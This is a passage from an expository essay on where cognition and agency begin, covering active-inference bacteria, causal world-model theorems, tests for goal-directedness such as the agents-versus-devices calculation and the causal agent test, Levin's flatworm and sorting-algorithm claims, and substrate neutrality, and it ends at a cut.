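Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, divide the range by the kind of model a system has of its surroundings. They work within active inference, the theory that living things perceive and act to keep prediction error low. They describe three imaginary creatures, loosely based on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, to show what each kind of model allows.

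The first creature can either run, swimming on in the same direction, or tumble, turning at random before setting off again. Its one fixed expectation is that nutrient molecules will occupy its surface receptors, so empty receptors produce a prediction error. If the error is smaller than it was a moment ago, the creature is heading towards food and keeps running. If the error is larger, it tumbles.

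This rule takes few resources and usually works. But the creature keeps no record beyond its last sample, so it can't remember where it has already looked or distinguish a real decline in nutrients from a chance fluctuation. One bad reading may make it tumble out of a rich stream. Corcoran and colleagues describe it as "locked in a perpetual present" and class it as thoroughly homeostatic.

The second creature has an extra layer that tracks how its readings change over longer periods, and a molecular clock with a cycle of about 24 hours. If the fluid around it gets colder and thicker at night, swimming takes more energy. At first the creature treats the extra energy use as a sign that it is in a bad place, and tumbles more often. Over time it links the extra energy use to a phase of its clock and moves the chemical reactions that need the most energy to the warmer hours. From then on it slows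 down before the cold arrives, which is an example of allostasis.

This creature keeps to its schedule even on an unusually cold morning. That wastes energy that day, but it keeps the creature from reacting to every temporary change. It has more trouble with sudden, lasting changes. If someone moved it from a European winter to an Australian summer, it would follow the wrong schedule until its estimates slowly caught up.

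The third creature can work out what it would sense if it ran or if it tumbled, under different assumptions about the world. Suppose sunlight dries up patches of nutrient, which makes tumbling riskier in sunny surroundings. The creature can compare the likely results in a sunny world and a shady one, judge which world is more like its own, and act accordingly. It can also review a past decision and work out whether another would have been better. Finally, it can act to gain information. If two explanations of a bad reading predict different conditions to its left, it can swim left to find out which is right.

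### Why only the third creature needs expected free energy

Variational free energy, the measure of uncertainty that systems minimise according to active inference, depends on observations a system has already made. This measure is enough for the first two creatures, because the first responds to its latest readings and the second to patterns in a long series of them. The second also predicts, but it doesn't compare the outcomes of its possible actions.

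To choose between running and tumbling by their results, a creature has to score observations that it hasn't made, some of which it never will. *Expected free energy* is a score of this kind. For each policy, a common form of it is

*G* = Σ *q*(*o*) ln[*q*(*o*) / *p*(*o*)] + *A*, summed over all possible observations *o*

Here *q*(*o*) is the probability that the creature will observe *o* if it follows the policy. *p*(*o*) is how strongly the creature expects to observe *o* given the kind of creature it is, which this theory treats as a preference. The sum is the *risk*, which measures how far the likely observations differ from the preferred ones. *A* is the *ambiguity*, which measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the creature knew the true state of the world.

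For example, suppose the creature expects food with probability 0.9 and its receptors never err, so *A* is zero. Running gives it a 50% chance of food in sun or shade. Tumbling gives it a 20% chance in the sun and a 70% chance in the shade. Then *G* is 0.51 for running, 1.36 for tumbling in the sun and 0.15 for tumbling in the shade. Lower is better, so the creature should run in the sun and tumble in the shade. To calculate these scores, it needs a model of what its actions lead to as well as its current readings.

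Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for systems that make such comparisons. They would count *E. coli* as cognitive if experiments showed that it seeks out information to plan its route. The animals they cite as showing signs of counterfactual processing are rodents, members of the crow family and primates. They acknowledge that real *E. coli* combines several senses and adjusts to context, so the first creature may have no living counterpart.

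It would be hard to tell by observation whether a creature compares its options. Corcoran and colleagues point out that a system may behave as if it minimised free energy without calculating it. The same applies to expected free energy. Evolution could have given a bacterium the fixed rule "tumble only in the shade", and in its usual surroundings that bacterium would behave just like one that compared its options. An experimenter could try to tell the two apart by making shade dangerous. A creature that compares its options should stop tumbling there as soon as it learns of the danger, even if tumbling in the shade has never harmed it.

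### Whether the range has a threshold

Pezzulo and Levin argue that the range is continuous. Every person began as an egg cell, and embryology shows no discrete step at which chemicals acquire a mind. They present planning and imagination as continuations of older abilities to predict and regulate. At the end of the 2020 paper on the three creatures, Corcoran and colleagues, including Pezzulo, concede that the boundary they draw may be wrong. If it is, they say, it would be better to think of a single dimension along which cognition "shades off" into simpler forms of regulation.

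Chis-Ciure and Levin also cite Lars Chittka, who studies the minds of bees. He sees no clear line between cognitive operations and processes such as classical conditioning, because the same neural circuits can support both simple associations and the learning of rules. One such rule is to respond to either of two signals but not to both together.

Neither argument rules out a threshold. An ability can appear at a definite point in a continuous process, just as builders put up a bridge gradually but nobody can cross it until the two halves meet. One circuit may also support two abilities that are still worth distinguishing.

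Comparison itself seems to come in degrees, which strengthens the gradualist case. A creature may compare two actions or a thousand, and look one step ahead or fifty. At the lower end, it might simulate a single action and take it if the result looks good enough, and it is hard to say whether that counts as comparing alternatives. Corcoran and colleagues accept differences of degree above their boundary. The boundary itself probably has borderline cases too, but they don't make the distinction useless for cases far from it.

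Coelho Mollo takes a middle position. He requires intelligent behaviour to be general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive often enough, where "often enough" excludes occasional successes that luck explains better. He keeps a threshold for intelligence because calling simpler systems slightly intelligent would add little to calling them cognitive. He leaves the threshold vague, and would place it where it is most useful to science.

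The two thresholds can give different results for the same system. Corcoran and colleagues would call the third creature cognitive because it compares the results of its actions. On Coelho Mollo's account it would probably not be intelligent, because it can only run and tumble and does only one kind of task. He also doesn't require an intelligent system to compare alternatives, since he thinks simpler internal structures may be enough for behaviour of limited generality. His threshold is easier to test because biologists can observe behaviour without knowing what produces it. But biologists who agree on everything an animal does could still disagree about whether it does those things often enough to count as intelligent.

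### Flatworms with a stored second head

Chis-Ciure and Levin claim that flatworms have "representations of counterfactual states". If this meant that flatworm tissues compare alternatives, it would put them at the counterfactual reasoning end of the range. The evidence comes from experiments in which briefly changing the voltage pattern made pieces of flatworm grow two heads, and grow two heads again after later cuts. According to *Darwin's agential materials*, a two-day intervention is enough.

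In the later rounds of cutting, researchers throw away the abnormal head and keep only a piece of the trunk, which still grows two heads. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* concludes from this that the change extends through the body. The review also says that a full explanation would have to show how the signals specify the right number of heads for each piece, beyond identifying molecules that the effect requires.

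The worms most relevant to the counterfactual claim look normal. After the treatment, some pieces grow into worms with one head and one tail but an altered voltage pattern. When researchers cut these worms again in plain water, some of the new pieces grow two heads. The pattern therefore doesn't record the worm's current body. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret it as a stored description of a "correct" worm, which guides regrowth if the animal is injured. Levin describes a similar memory in deer. A wound to an antler can lead to an extra branch in the same place in later years, after the deer has shed the original antlers.

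The flatworm's pattern is counterfactual in that it corresponds to a body the worm doesn't have and has an effect only if the worm is cut. But the same is true of an unplugged thermostat set to 25 °C in a cold house. Its dial stores a temperature the room doesn't have, and the setting has no effect until someone plugs the thermostat in.

To compare alternatives, a system must have at least two possible outcomes, estimate what each would lead to, and choose based on those estimates. A stored target is not enough. The worm experiments show that researchers can change the target and that the tissue then builds towards it, but they don't show that the tissue compares the results of growing one head or two. The evidence would be better if two heads were an advantage in some conditions and one head in others, and pieces of worm grew the better number in conditions that neither they nor their ancestors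 had met.

Chis-Ciure and Levin make the claim partly in reply to the philosopher Fred Adams, who argues that genuine cognition requires representations that can be wrong. A pattern for two heads in a one-headed worm is a target, and a target isn't wrong just because nothing matches it yet, any more than a shopping list is wrong before anyone has gone shopping. Chis-Ciure and Levin's other reply, that growing tissues sometimes misread stored patterns or other signals and develop abnormally as a result, is closer to what Adams asks for.

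### Prediction, intervention and counterfactuals

Corcoran and colleagues use "counterfactual" both for actions a creature could take next and for actions it could have taken. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, uses the word more narrowly. He distinguishes three levels of question.

- *Prediction* asks what one can expect after seeing something. The probability that a room is warm when its thermometer shows a high reading is *P*(warm | high reading).
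- *Intervention* asks what will happen if someone changes something. If a person holds a lighter under the thermometer, the reading rises but the room stays as it was. Pearl writes the probability that the room is warm in this case as *P*(warm | do(high reading)), which is the same as the probability that it was warm anyway.
- *Counterfactuals* ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what actually happened.

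Full knowledge of interventions doesn't settle every counterfactual question. Suppose researchers give a drug to a random half of the patients with a deadly disease, and half of the patients in each group survive. The drug may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have survived. The trial would have the same result either way. But if a patient named Anna received the drug and died, she would have died without it in the first case and lived in the second.

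A creature that works out whether to run or tumble next is reasoning at Pearl's second level. It needs the third level only to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular past occasion. The boundary that Corcoran and colleagues draw depends on whether a creature compares expected free energies, which it can do without counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense.

### What success in many settings requires

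Agent-based definitions measure success, so they leave open whether a successful agent needs a model of its surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because it can sense the world directly instead. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that in one broad class of tasks, an agent that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment.

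A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets each morning on whether a lawn is wet, and the lawn is wet on 20% of mornings. The agent should bet that it is dry. A researcher then tells the agent that someone will soak the lawn on a randomly chosen share *q* of mornings. The chance of a wet lawn becomes *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*), which reaches 50% when *q* is 37.5%. An agent that always makes the best bet will switch to "wet" at that point. A researcher who didn't know how often the lawn is normally wet could calculate the 20% from the value of *q* at which the agent switches. By changing other variables too, such as rain, the researcher could also discover which ones affect the lawn and how strongly.

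If the agent isn't perfect, the model researchers can recover is only approximate. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow roughly in proportion to it. The model may also lack some weak causal links.

The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under every change to a single variable, where the change doesn't depend on the other variables, and under random mixtures of such changes. The theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's success, and it fails in rare, finely balanced environments. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of bets and diagnoses but not of most of what animals do. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that covers tasks in which the decision affects the environment.

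*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also studies agents that change their environment, but it varies the goals and keeps the environment the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent can see the current state, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent with failure rate *δ* has at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance of achieving each goal.

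Here too, researchers can recover the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is for the door to open either on at most *k* of the next 100 pushes or on more than *k*, and its first action must commit it to one of these options. A perfect robot will choose the first option if *k* is 70 or more and the second if *k* is lower. Researchers can infer the probability that the door will open from the value of *k* at which the robot switches.

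In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, researchers can recover an estimate whose error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For *P* = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.01 if it can handle sequences of 5,001. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate must handle sequences of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Even an unreliable agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned much about its environment.

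Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. Even if it always acts optimally, its policy puts no useful limit on any of the probabilities. But the formula doesn't give a sharp threshold between acting for the moment and planning ahead. When *P* is 0.5, even for a perfect agent pursuing sequences of three sub-goals, the formula guarantees only that an estimate is wrong by at most 0.5, which is true of any estimate. The guarantee becomes more precise as the goals get longer, which fits the gradualist view better.

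The researchers tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

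Neither theorem extends to counterfactuals, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. Richens and Everitt's result is enough to answer all questions about interventions on the relevant variables, but Anna's case shows that those answers may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. Richens and colleagues say that simulating counterfactuals requires additional assumptions about the environment's structure.

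The theorem doesn't even guarantee full knowledge of interventions. The second imaginary bacterium lives in a fluid that gets thicker as it gets colder. If temperature and thickness always change together, an agent can pursue any goal in that fluid without knowing which causes the other. But if someone thickens the fluid with a chemical, the agent needs to know that the thickening won't make the fluid colder. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

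As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems also show only that an agent's policy contains the information in a model, not that the agent uses that information to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would contain the same information. An agent that looked up its actions in the table could succeed at every goal, but it would not be cognitive by Corcoran and colleagues' standard, because it would never compare the results of different actions.

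## Whether a goal belongs to the system or to its observer

An experimenter has to know what a system's goals are before measuring how well it reaches them. People can say what they want, but an observer has to infer the goal of a tissue or a thermostat from what it does. Critics of functional definitions object that an observer can treat whatever a system ends up doing as its goal, which would make everything intelligent.

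### A ball that outscores an amoeba

Search efficiency, *K*, lets us state the objection in numbers. Suppose a track runs downhill for 1,000 steps from a closed end, and the bottom counts as the solution. A blind searcher that starts at the top and steps up or down at random needs about 1,000² = 1,000,000 steps to get there. A ball needs 1,000. So

*K* = log₁₀(1,000,000 / 1,000) = 3

Chis-Ciure and Levin gave an amoeba a score of 2.2 to 2.3. Scores on different problems are hard to compare, but the ball's score is awkward for the measure even without that comparison. The ball does a thousand times better than chance, yet few people would say it is solving a problem.

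If a wall with a sloping face is put across the track halfway down, ten of the 1,000 steps lead up instead of down. The blind searcher ignores height, so it still needs about a million steps. A dog that climbs the wall takes 1,000 steps and has a *K* of 3. A slowly rolling ball stops at the wall and never arrives, so it gets the worst possible score.

Like James's iron filings, the ball has only one means of reaching its end, so a definition that requires varied means excludes it. The formula for *K* has no such requirement, because it only divides one cost by another. Chis-Ciure and Levin's verbal definition mentions unforeseen obstacles, but these affect *K* only if the experimenter builds them into the test.

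The ball's *K* also depends on how many tracks have walls. Suppose the experimenter uses many tracks, stops each run after 10 million steps, and counts a failure as 10 million. If one track in ten has a wall, the ball's average is about a million steps and its *K* is about 0. With a wall on one track in a hundred its *K* is about 1, and with a wall on one in a thousand it is about 2. The experimenter also chooses the limit of 10 million steps. A *K* score is therefore much more informative with a list of the obstacles the system faced.

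### Goals as engineering hypotheses

The philosopher Daniel Dennett dealt with such cases differently. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) summarises two of his strategies for predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, one uses the laws of physics and what one knows about the thing's construction. In the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is worth taking when it helps. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict the curve of the stone's path, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain it.

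Levin's axis of persuadability is a practical version of this idea. For Levin, the claim that a tissue has a goal is an engineering hypothesis that treating the tissue as goal-directed will make it easier to predict and control. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines goals in the same way, so that a goal exists whenever the tools of a goal-based framework work well for engineers. By this standard, even a bowling ball has a tiny but "not 0" degree of goal-directedness, because someone building a roller coaster has to get the ball up the hill but can rely on it to come down by itself.

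This is a partial concession to the objection. If everything that follows an energy gradient has a goal, then knowing that a system has one tells us very little, and only the degree of goal-directedness can distinguish one system from another. As long as the track is clear, saying that the ball "has the goal of reaching the bottom" adds nothing to saying that it "rolls downhill". At the wall, anyone who expected the ball to take a detour because it had that goal would be wrong.

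An observer who attributes a goal to a system can be wrong in the sense that the resulting predictions fail. But Levin Lab also holds that a system's competency has no unique, objective, correct value. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that observers can make mistakes in detecting agency, because without a correct value it is unclear what they would be getting wrong.

The lab's own example suggests an answer. Almost any tissue in a frog embryo, including gut, can form eyes in response to electrical signals, although experiments with the gene Pax6 had suggested that only tissue at the front could. It seems natural to say that the gut tissue could do this all along and that earlier experimenters had missed it. Observers differ in which treatments they think to try, but a tissue's response to a given treatment doesn't depend on the observer.

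No experiment can show that a system lacks goals altogether, because a more skilful experimenter might always find one. The claim that a tissue has some undiscovered goal is therefore nearly untestable, but experiments can test whether the tissue will reach a particular state despite a particular obstacle.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between Dennett's two stances into a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* by giving a rule that produces outputs from inputs, and as an *agent* by naming something that it optimises. An observer who gives the two kinds of description equal probability at the start can then apply Bayes' rule:

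*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / [*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many descriptions of that kind. The thermostat is close to the border between device and agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the set value" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is a clearer case of an agent. It can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only the statement that it wants to win at Go.

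To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move from what is in front of it and its previous move, which gives 24 situations and over 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. The alternative is to describe it as an agent that heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some errors. The table gives the surprise, −ln *P*(behaviour), under each description. Lower surprise means a better fit, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better-fitting description by about 2.7.

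| What the triangle did | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for magenta, then switched to green | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

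The direct trip to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The slow trip to the blue balloon is also more probable for an agent, because a simple device would be unlikely to get there. Neither description fits the random moves well, but the test has no third option, so it gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

The result for the change of target depends on what the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues had to allow for an agent changing its goal. Without that possibility, the surprise is 92.1 if the system is treated as an agent, and the same moves favour a device. The triangle that followed the walls might also have looked more like an agent if the list of goals, which contained only balloons, had included staying near a wall. Once the observer has fixed both lists, however, the calculation has one right answer, and calling the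 circling triangle an agent is wrong.

An observer could avoid choosing a list of devices and goals by including every computable one, weighted by description length as in universal intelligence, Υ. But the devices would then include programs that take a goal and work out the best action. The advantage of calling something an agent could never exceed a limit set by the length of such a program's description, no matter how long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need.

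### The causal test and the rewired thermostat

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this test depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow, so it might count as an agent under the test. They propose instead to call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The ball also fails, because it would roll down just as before even if a lift at the bottom carried it back to the top.

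Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it chose only 75% of the time. Otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3, so it should choose right.

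The causal test uses two kinds of variable. The first kind describes what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, a second variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, for getting the cheese it is where the cheese tends to be, and for the choice it is the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism over many trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change, and holds everything else fixed. If another mechanism responds, the experimenter draws an arrow to it from the changed mechanism.

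If the cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time, choosing left gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it, so the mouse changes its policy. It also changes its policy if the ice becomes so slippery that it goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The experimenter therefore draws arrows to the policy from both the cheese's location and the ice's slipperiness.

To find out which of these the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the causal links between them. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, and the mouse keeps responding to where the cheese is, but only while its choice affects its position. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as what the mouse values.

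They prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and values if agents always choose the best policy and don't switch between equally good ones without a reason, and if the experimenter can set every mechanism in a way the agents can notice. The procedure can also fail when agents share a goal. For example, it treats a person and a robot assistant with the same goal as a single agent.

The thermostat is a harder case. Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room. At 19 °C the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. It doesn't swap its two rules, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, for AI programs that learn from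 rewards, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once that policy stops learning. Their view of trained policies fits current language models less well, because these models can work out what their actions do in an unfamiliar game without further training.

The thermostat still passes the earlier test of opening a window. An open window changes the temperature, while rewiring the heater changes what the thermostat's actions do. A system can recover from one kind of disturbance but not the other, so the claim that it returns to its goal when disturbed is incomplete unless it specifies which disturbances.

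A thermostat that passes both tests would be easy to build. It could check whether the room warms up when the heater is on, and swap its rules if the room cools instead. It would then be an agent on this definition, but not much more intelligent than an ordinary thermostat. The test shows whether a system's choices depend on their consequences, not how well it solves problems. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition but also requires a system to be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes.

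One could do a similar experiment on an amoeba by making its pseudopods carry it away from cyclic AMP. If the cell kept extending them in the same direction, the cell alone would not count as an agent under this test. The cell together with the evolutionary process that shaped it might still count as one.

### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If nobody had thought to include the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to agency in general. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without first making a choice.

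The boundary between a system and its surroundings can shift. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may treat it as part of themselves or as part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing. Kenton and colleagues found that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables. Goals are too easy to attribute, since even a broken thermostat with its output fixed at 20 °C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 °C", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

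Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a *reference frame*, and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, and reserves agency for the highest class.

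The objection seems to confuse dependence on a frame of reference with dependence on opinion. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, it is a fact that the thermostat alone doesn't adapt to a rewired heater, and that the thermostat together with its designers would. The alternative proposal also needs a boundary between system and environment, because it refers to a sensory mechanism that links the environment to the system's internal states.

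Abel and colleagues weaken their case by calling the choice of frame arbitrary. They also suggest that observers might choose frames by how well those frames predict and explain behaviour, which wouldn't be arbitrary. But nobody has yet provided rules for agency like the exact ones physicists use to convert a speed from one frame to another.

### Sorting algorithms and delayed gratification

Levin's group has looked for goal-directed behaviour in sorting algorithms, short programs that put a list of numbers in order. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, chose them because every step is known, so no undiscovered mechanism could explain a surprising result. Normally one program controls the whole list, but in this study each number followed its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, for example, a number swaps places with its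 left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. The researchers also froze some numbers, which then did not make the moves their rule required.

They were looking for *delayed gratification*, the ability to move away from a goal in order to get closer to it later, as the dog does at the fence. They measured progress by *sortedness*, the share of numbers in the right order relative to the number before them. When sortedness falls and then rises again, the score for delayed gratification is

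(rise − fall) / fall

In bubble sort, the average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. In insertion sort, where numbers move only to the left, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a random walker also moves away from its goal at times, but they argue that bubble sort and insertion sort are different because they backtrack more when there are more obstacles.

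Sorting a list of four numbers gives a reason for doubt. In 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Bubble sort can swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3, with only one pair in order. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 3, 4, with all three in order. The number of ordered pairs has fallen by one and then risen by two, so the score for delayed gratification is 1.

But one could instead count all the pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. That number goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers the count by exactly one, so by this measure neither bubble sort nor insertion sort ever moves away from its goal. The extra backtracking with frozen numbers still needs an explanation, but the frozen numbers may change the sequence of swaps in a way that makes sortedness dip more.

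It is also doubtful that the numbers in bubble sort can get around every obstacle. A number that can only swap with its neighbours can't get past one that nothing can move, so the numbers on each side are sorted separately. That should leave up to two errors at each immovable number. Zhang and colleagues found averages of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 errors with one, two and three immovable numbers, just under two each. Bubble sort did better when other numbers could still move the frozen ones, with no errors for one frozen number and an average of 2.64 for three.

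The list has a goal in the thin sense that a thermostat does, since the numbers will sort themselves again if someone scrambles them. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as having no feedback, because no step checks whether a swap worked. Still, the rules compare each number with others before moving it, so its next move depends on the disorder that remains. The list fails the causal test, because the numbers would keep following the same rules even if someone changed the program so that the instruction to move left moved a number right.

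Zhang and colleagues also mixed numbers that followed different algorithms, and found that those with the same algorithm tended to cluster during sorting. In lists with repeated values, some of this clustering lasted to the end, and they suggest that such behaviour can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69 on their scale. But a list can settle at a value without aiming for it. If someone broke up the clusters in a sorted list by exchanging equal numbers, the list would still be sorted, so the algorithms would make no more swaps and the clusters would not form again. The researchers' own explanation for the clustering, that numbers with a faster algorithm reach their places first, doesn't require a goal.

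In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim objects that once each number has its own program, the researchers are no longer studying the original algorithms. The objection is fair for the clustering, but the ordinary versions, with one program in control, also showed delayed gratification on the same measure.

### Who chooses the reward

Agent-based definitions raise the same question. In the agent–environment loop, the reward defines the goal, but someone has to decide what earns a reward. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, point out that some states of an environment are better than others relative to a goal, but the environment doesn't literally give rewards. A thermostat set to 20 °C does very well if a warm room earns 1 and a cold room 0. In a wine cellar, where cold earns 1 and warm 0, the same thermostat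 does very badly, although it behaves the same way.

An observer can't determine the reward from behaviour alone. Abel and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple reward functions. An observer must also decide what counts as the agent. In a program that learns with a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two.

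Legg and Hutter's score Υ partly avoids the problem, because it covers all computable environments and no single observer picks the goal. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that a universal goal of this kind is absurd, since any sequence of actions that serves some goals will harm others. That is true of a fixed sequence, but an agent that learns from its rewards can find out which goal applies. The same agent could then keep a living room warm and a wine cellar cold. Υ is therefore a coherent measure of how well an agent serves whatever goals its rewards convey, but it doesn't measure whether the agent has goals of its own.

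### How goals arise

Weinbaum and Veitas's main objection is that a definition with fixed goals leaves out how goals arise. The boundary between an agent and its surroundings first has to form, and certain states have to come to matter to the agent. In their view, general intelligence begins with identifying problems, well before anyone solves them. They also mention agents that meet without knowing each other's goals, and whose goals take shape as they interact. They call the process in which agents, boundaries and goals emerge together *open-ended intelligence*.

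The objection also applies to problem spaces, because nobody can calculate *K* without saying which states count as solutions. Levin's view partly answers it, since he allows an agent's borders to change, and he and Pezzulo treat the capacity to take on new goals as part of intelligence. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that organisms, unlike AI, can judge which problems are relevant, according to the podcast Brain Inspired's (2026) summary of his view. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. The objection alone doesn't establish this, because current definitions could leave out how goals form in machines, as they do for organisms.

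Weinbaum and Veitas have found a real gap but don't offer a way to measure what fills it. They admit that one can never speak clearly of open-ended intelligence. Without a goal there is no difference between success and failure, so it is hard to say what would make one process of forming goals more intelligent than another.

A more modest approach traces a goal back one step at a time and applies the causal test at each step. The thermostat's target of 20 °C comes from the occupant, who would turn the dial up if 20 °C felt cold. The occupant's preference for warmth comes partly from evolution, which would have favoured a different preference if human bodies worked best in the cold. Evolution adapts organisms to the consequences of what they do, so it might pass the test for an agent, but many biologists would deny that it has a goal. If they are right, neither *K* nor Υ can score the process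 that the other goals came from.

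## Whether the material and the inner workings matter

Once experimenters agree on a system's goal, they can measure how well the system reaches it without knowing what the system is made of. Supporters of both families of definition see this as a strength and call their definitions *substrate-neutral* (the substrate is the physical material in which a process runs). The term can mean three things, which are easier to see with clocks.

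A clock can be defined as a device for telling the time, without mentioning any material. Whether several materials can do the job is a question of fact, and they can, since pendulums, quartz crystals and caesium atoms all keep time. But the material greatly affects how well a clock works. A cheap quartz watch drifts by seconds a week, while the best caesium clocks drift by less than a second in a million years.

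Someone can accept any one of these three claims without the others: that a definition of intelligence names no material, that many materials can support intelligence, and that the material makes no difference to how intelligent a system is. For example, a biologist could define intelligence without mentioning neurons and then discover that only neurons produce it.

Multiple realisability, one of Coelho Mollo's requirements for a definition, is also the usual argument that many materials can support intelligence. If neurons and silicon chips can both produce an ability, a definition that requires neurons leaves out a case it should cover. For example, people and language models can both work out the unstated rule of a new grid puzzle. Coelho Mollo distinguishes two versions of the idea, in which the same ability may come from different physical structures or from different arrangements of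 inner steps. Bubble sort and insertion sort put a list in order by different steps, and either can be carried out by a chip or by a person sorting a pack of cards.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trace this *functionalist* view, that intelligence is complex information processing in any material, to a 1976 hypothesis by Newell and Simon. The argument has to be made separately for each ability. It shows that silicon can support what machines have already done, but not that it can support everything a brain does, or what resources that would take.

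### Adams on what a representation needs

Fred Adams objects that biologists who report "learning" and "memory" in cells have broadened the meanings of those words rather than found real learning or memory. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he holds that real cognition needs representations that are about something, present it under a particular aspect, and can be wrong.

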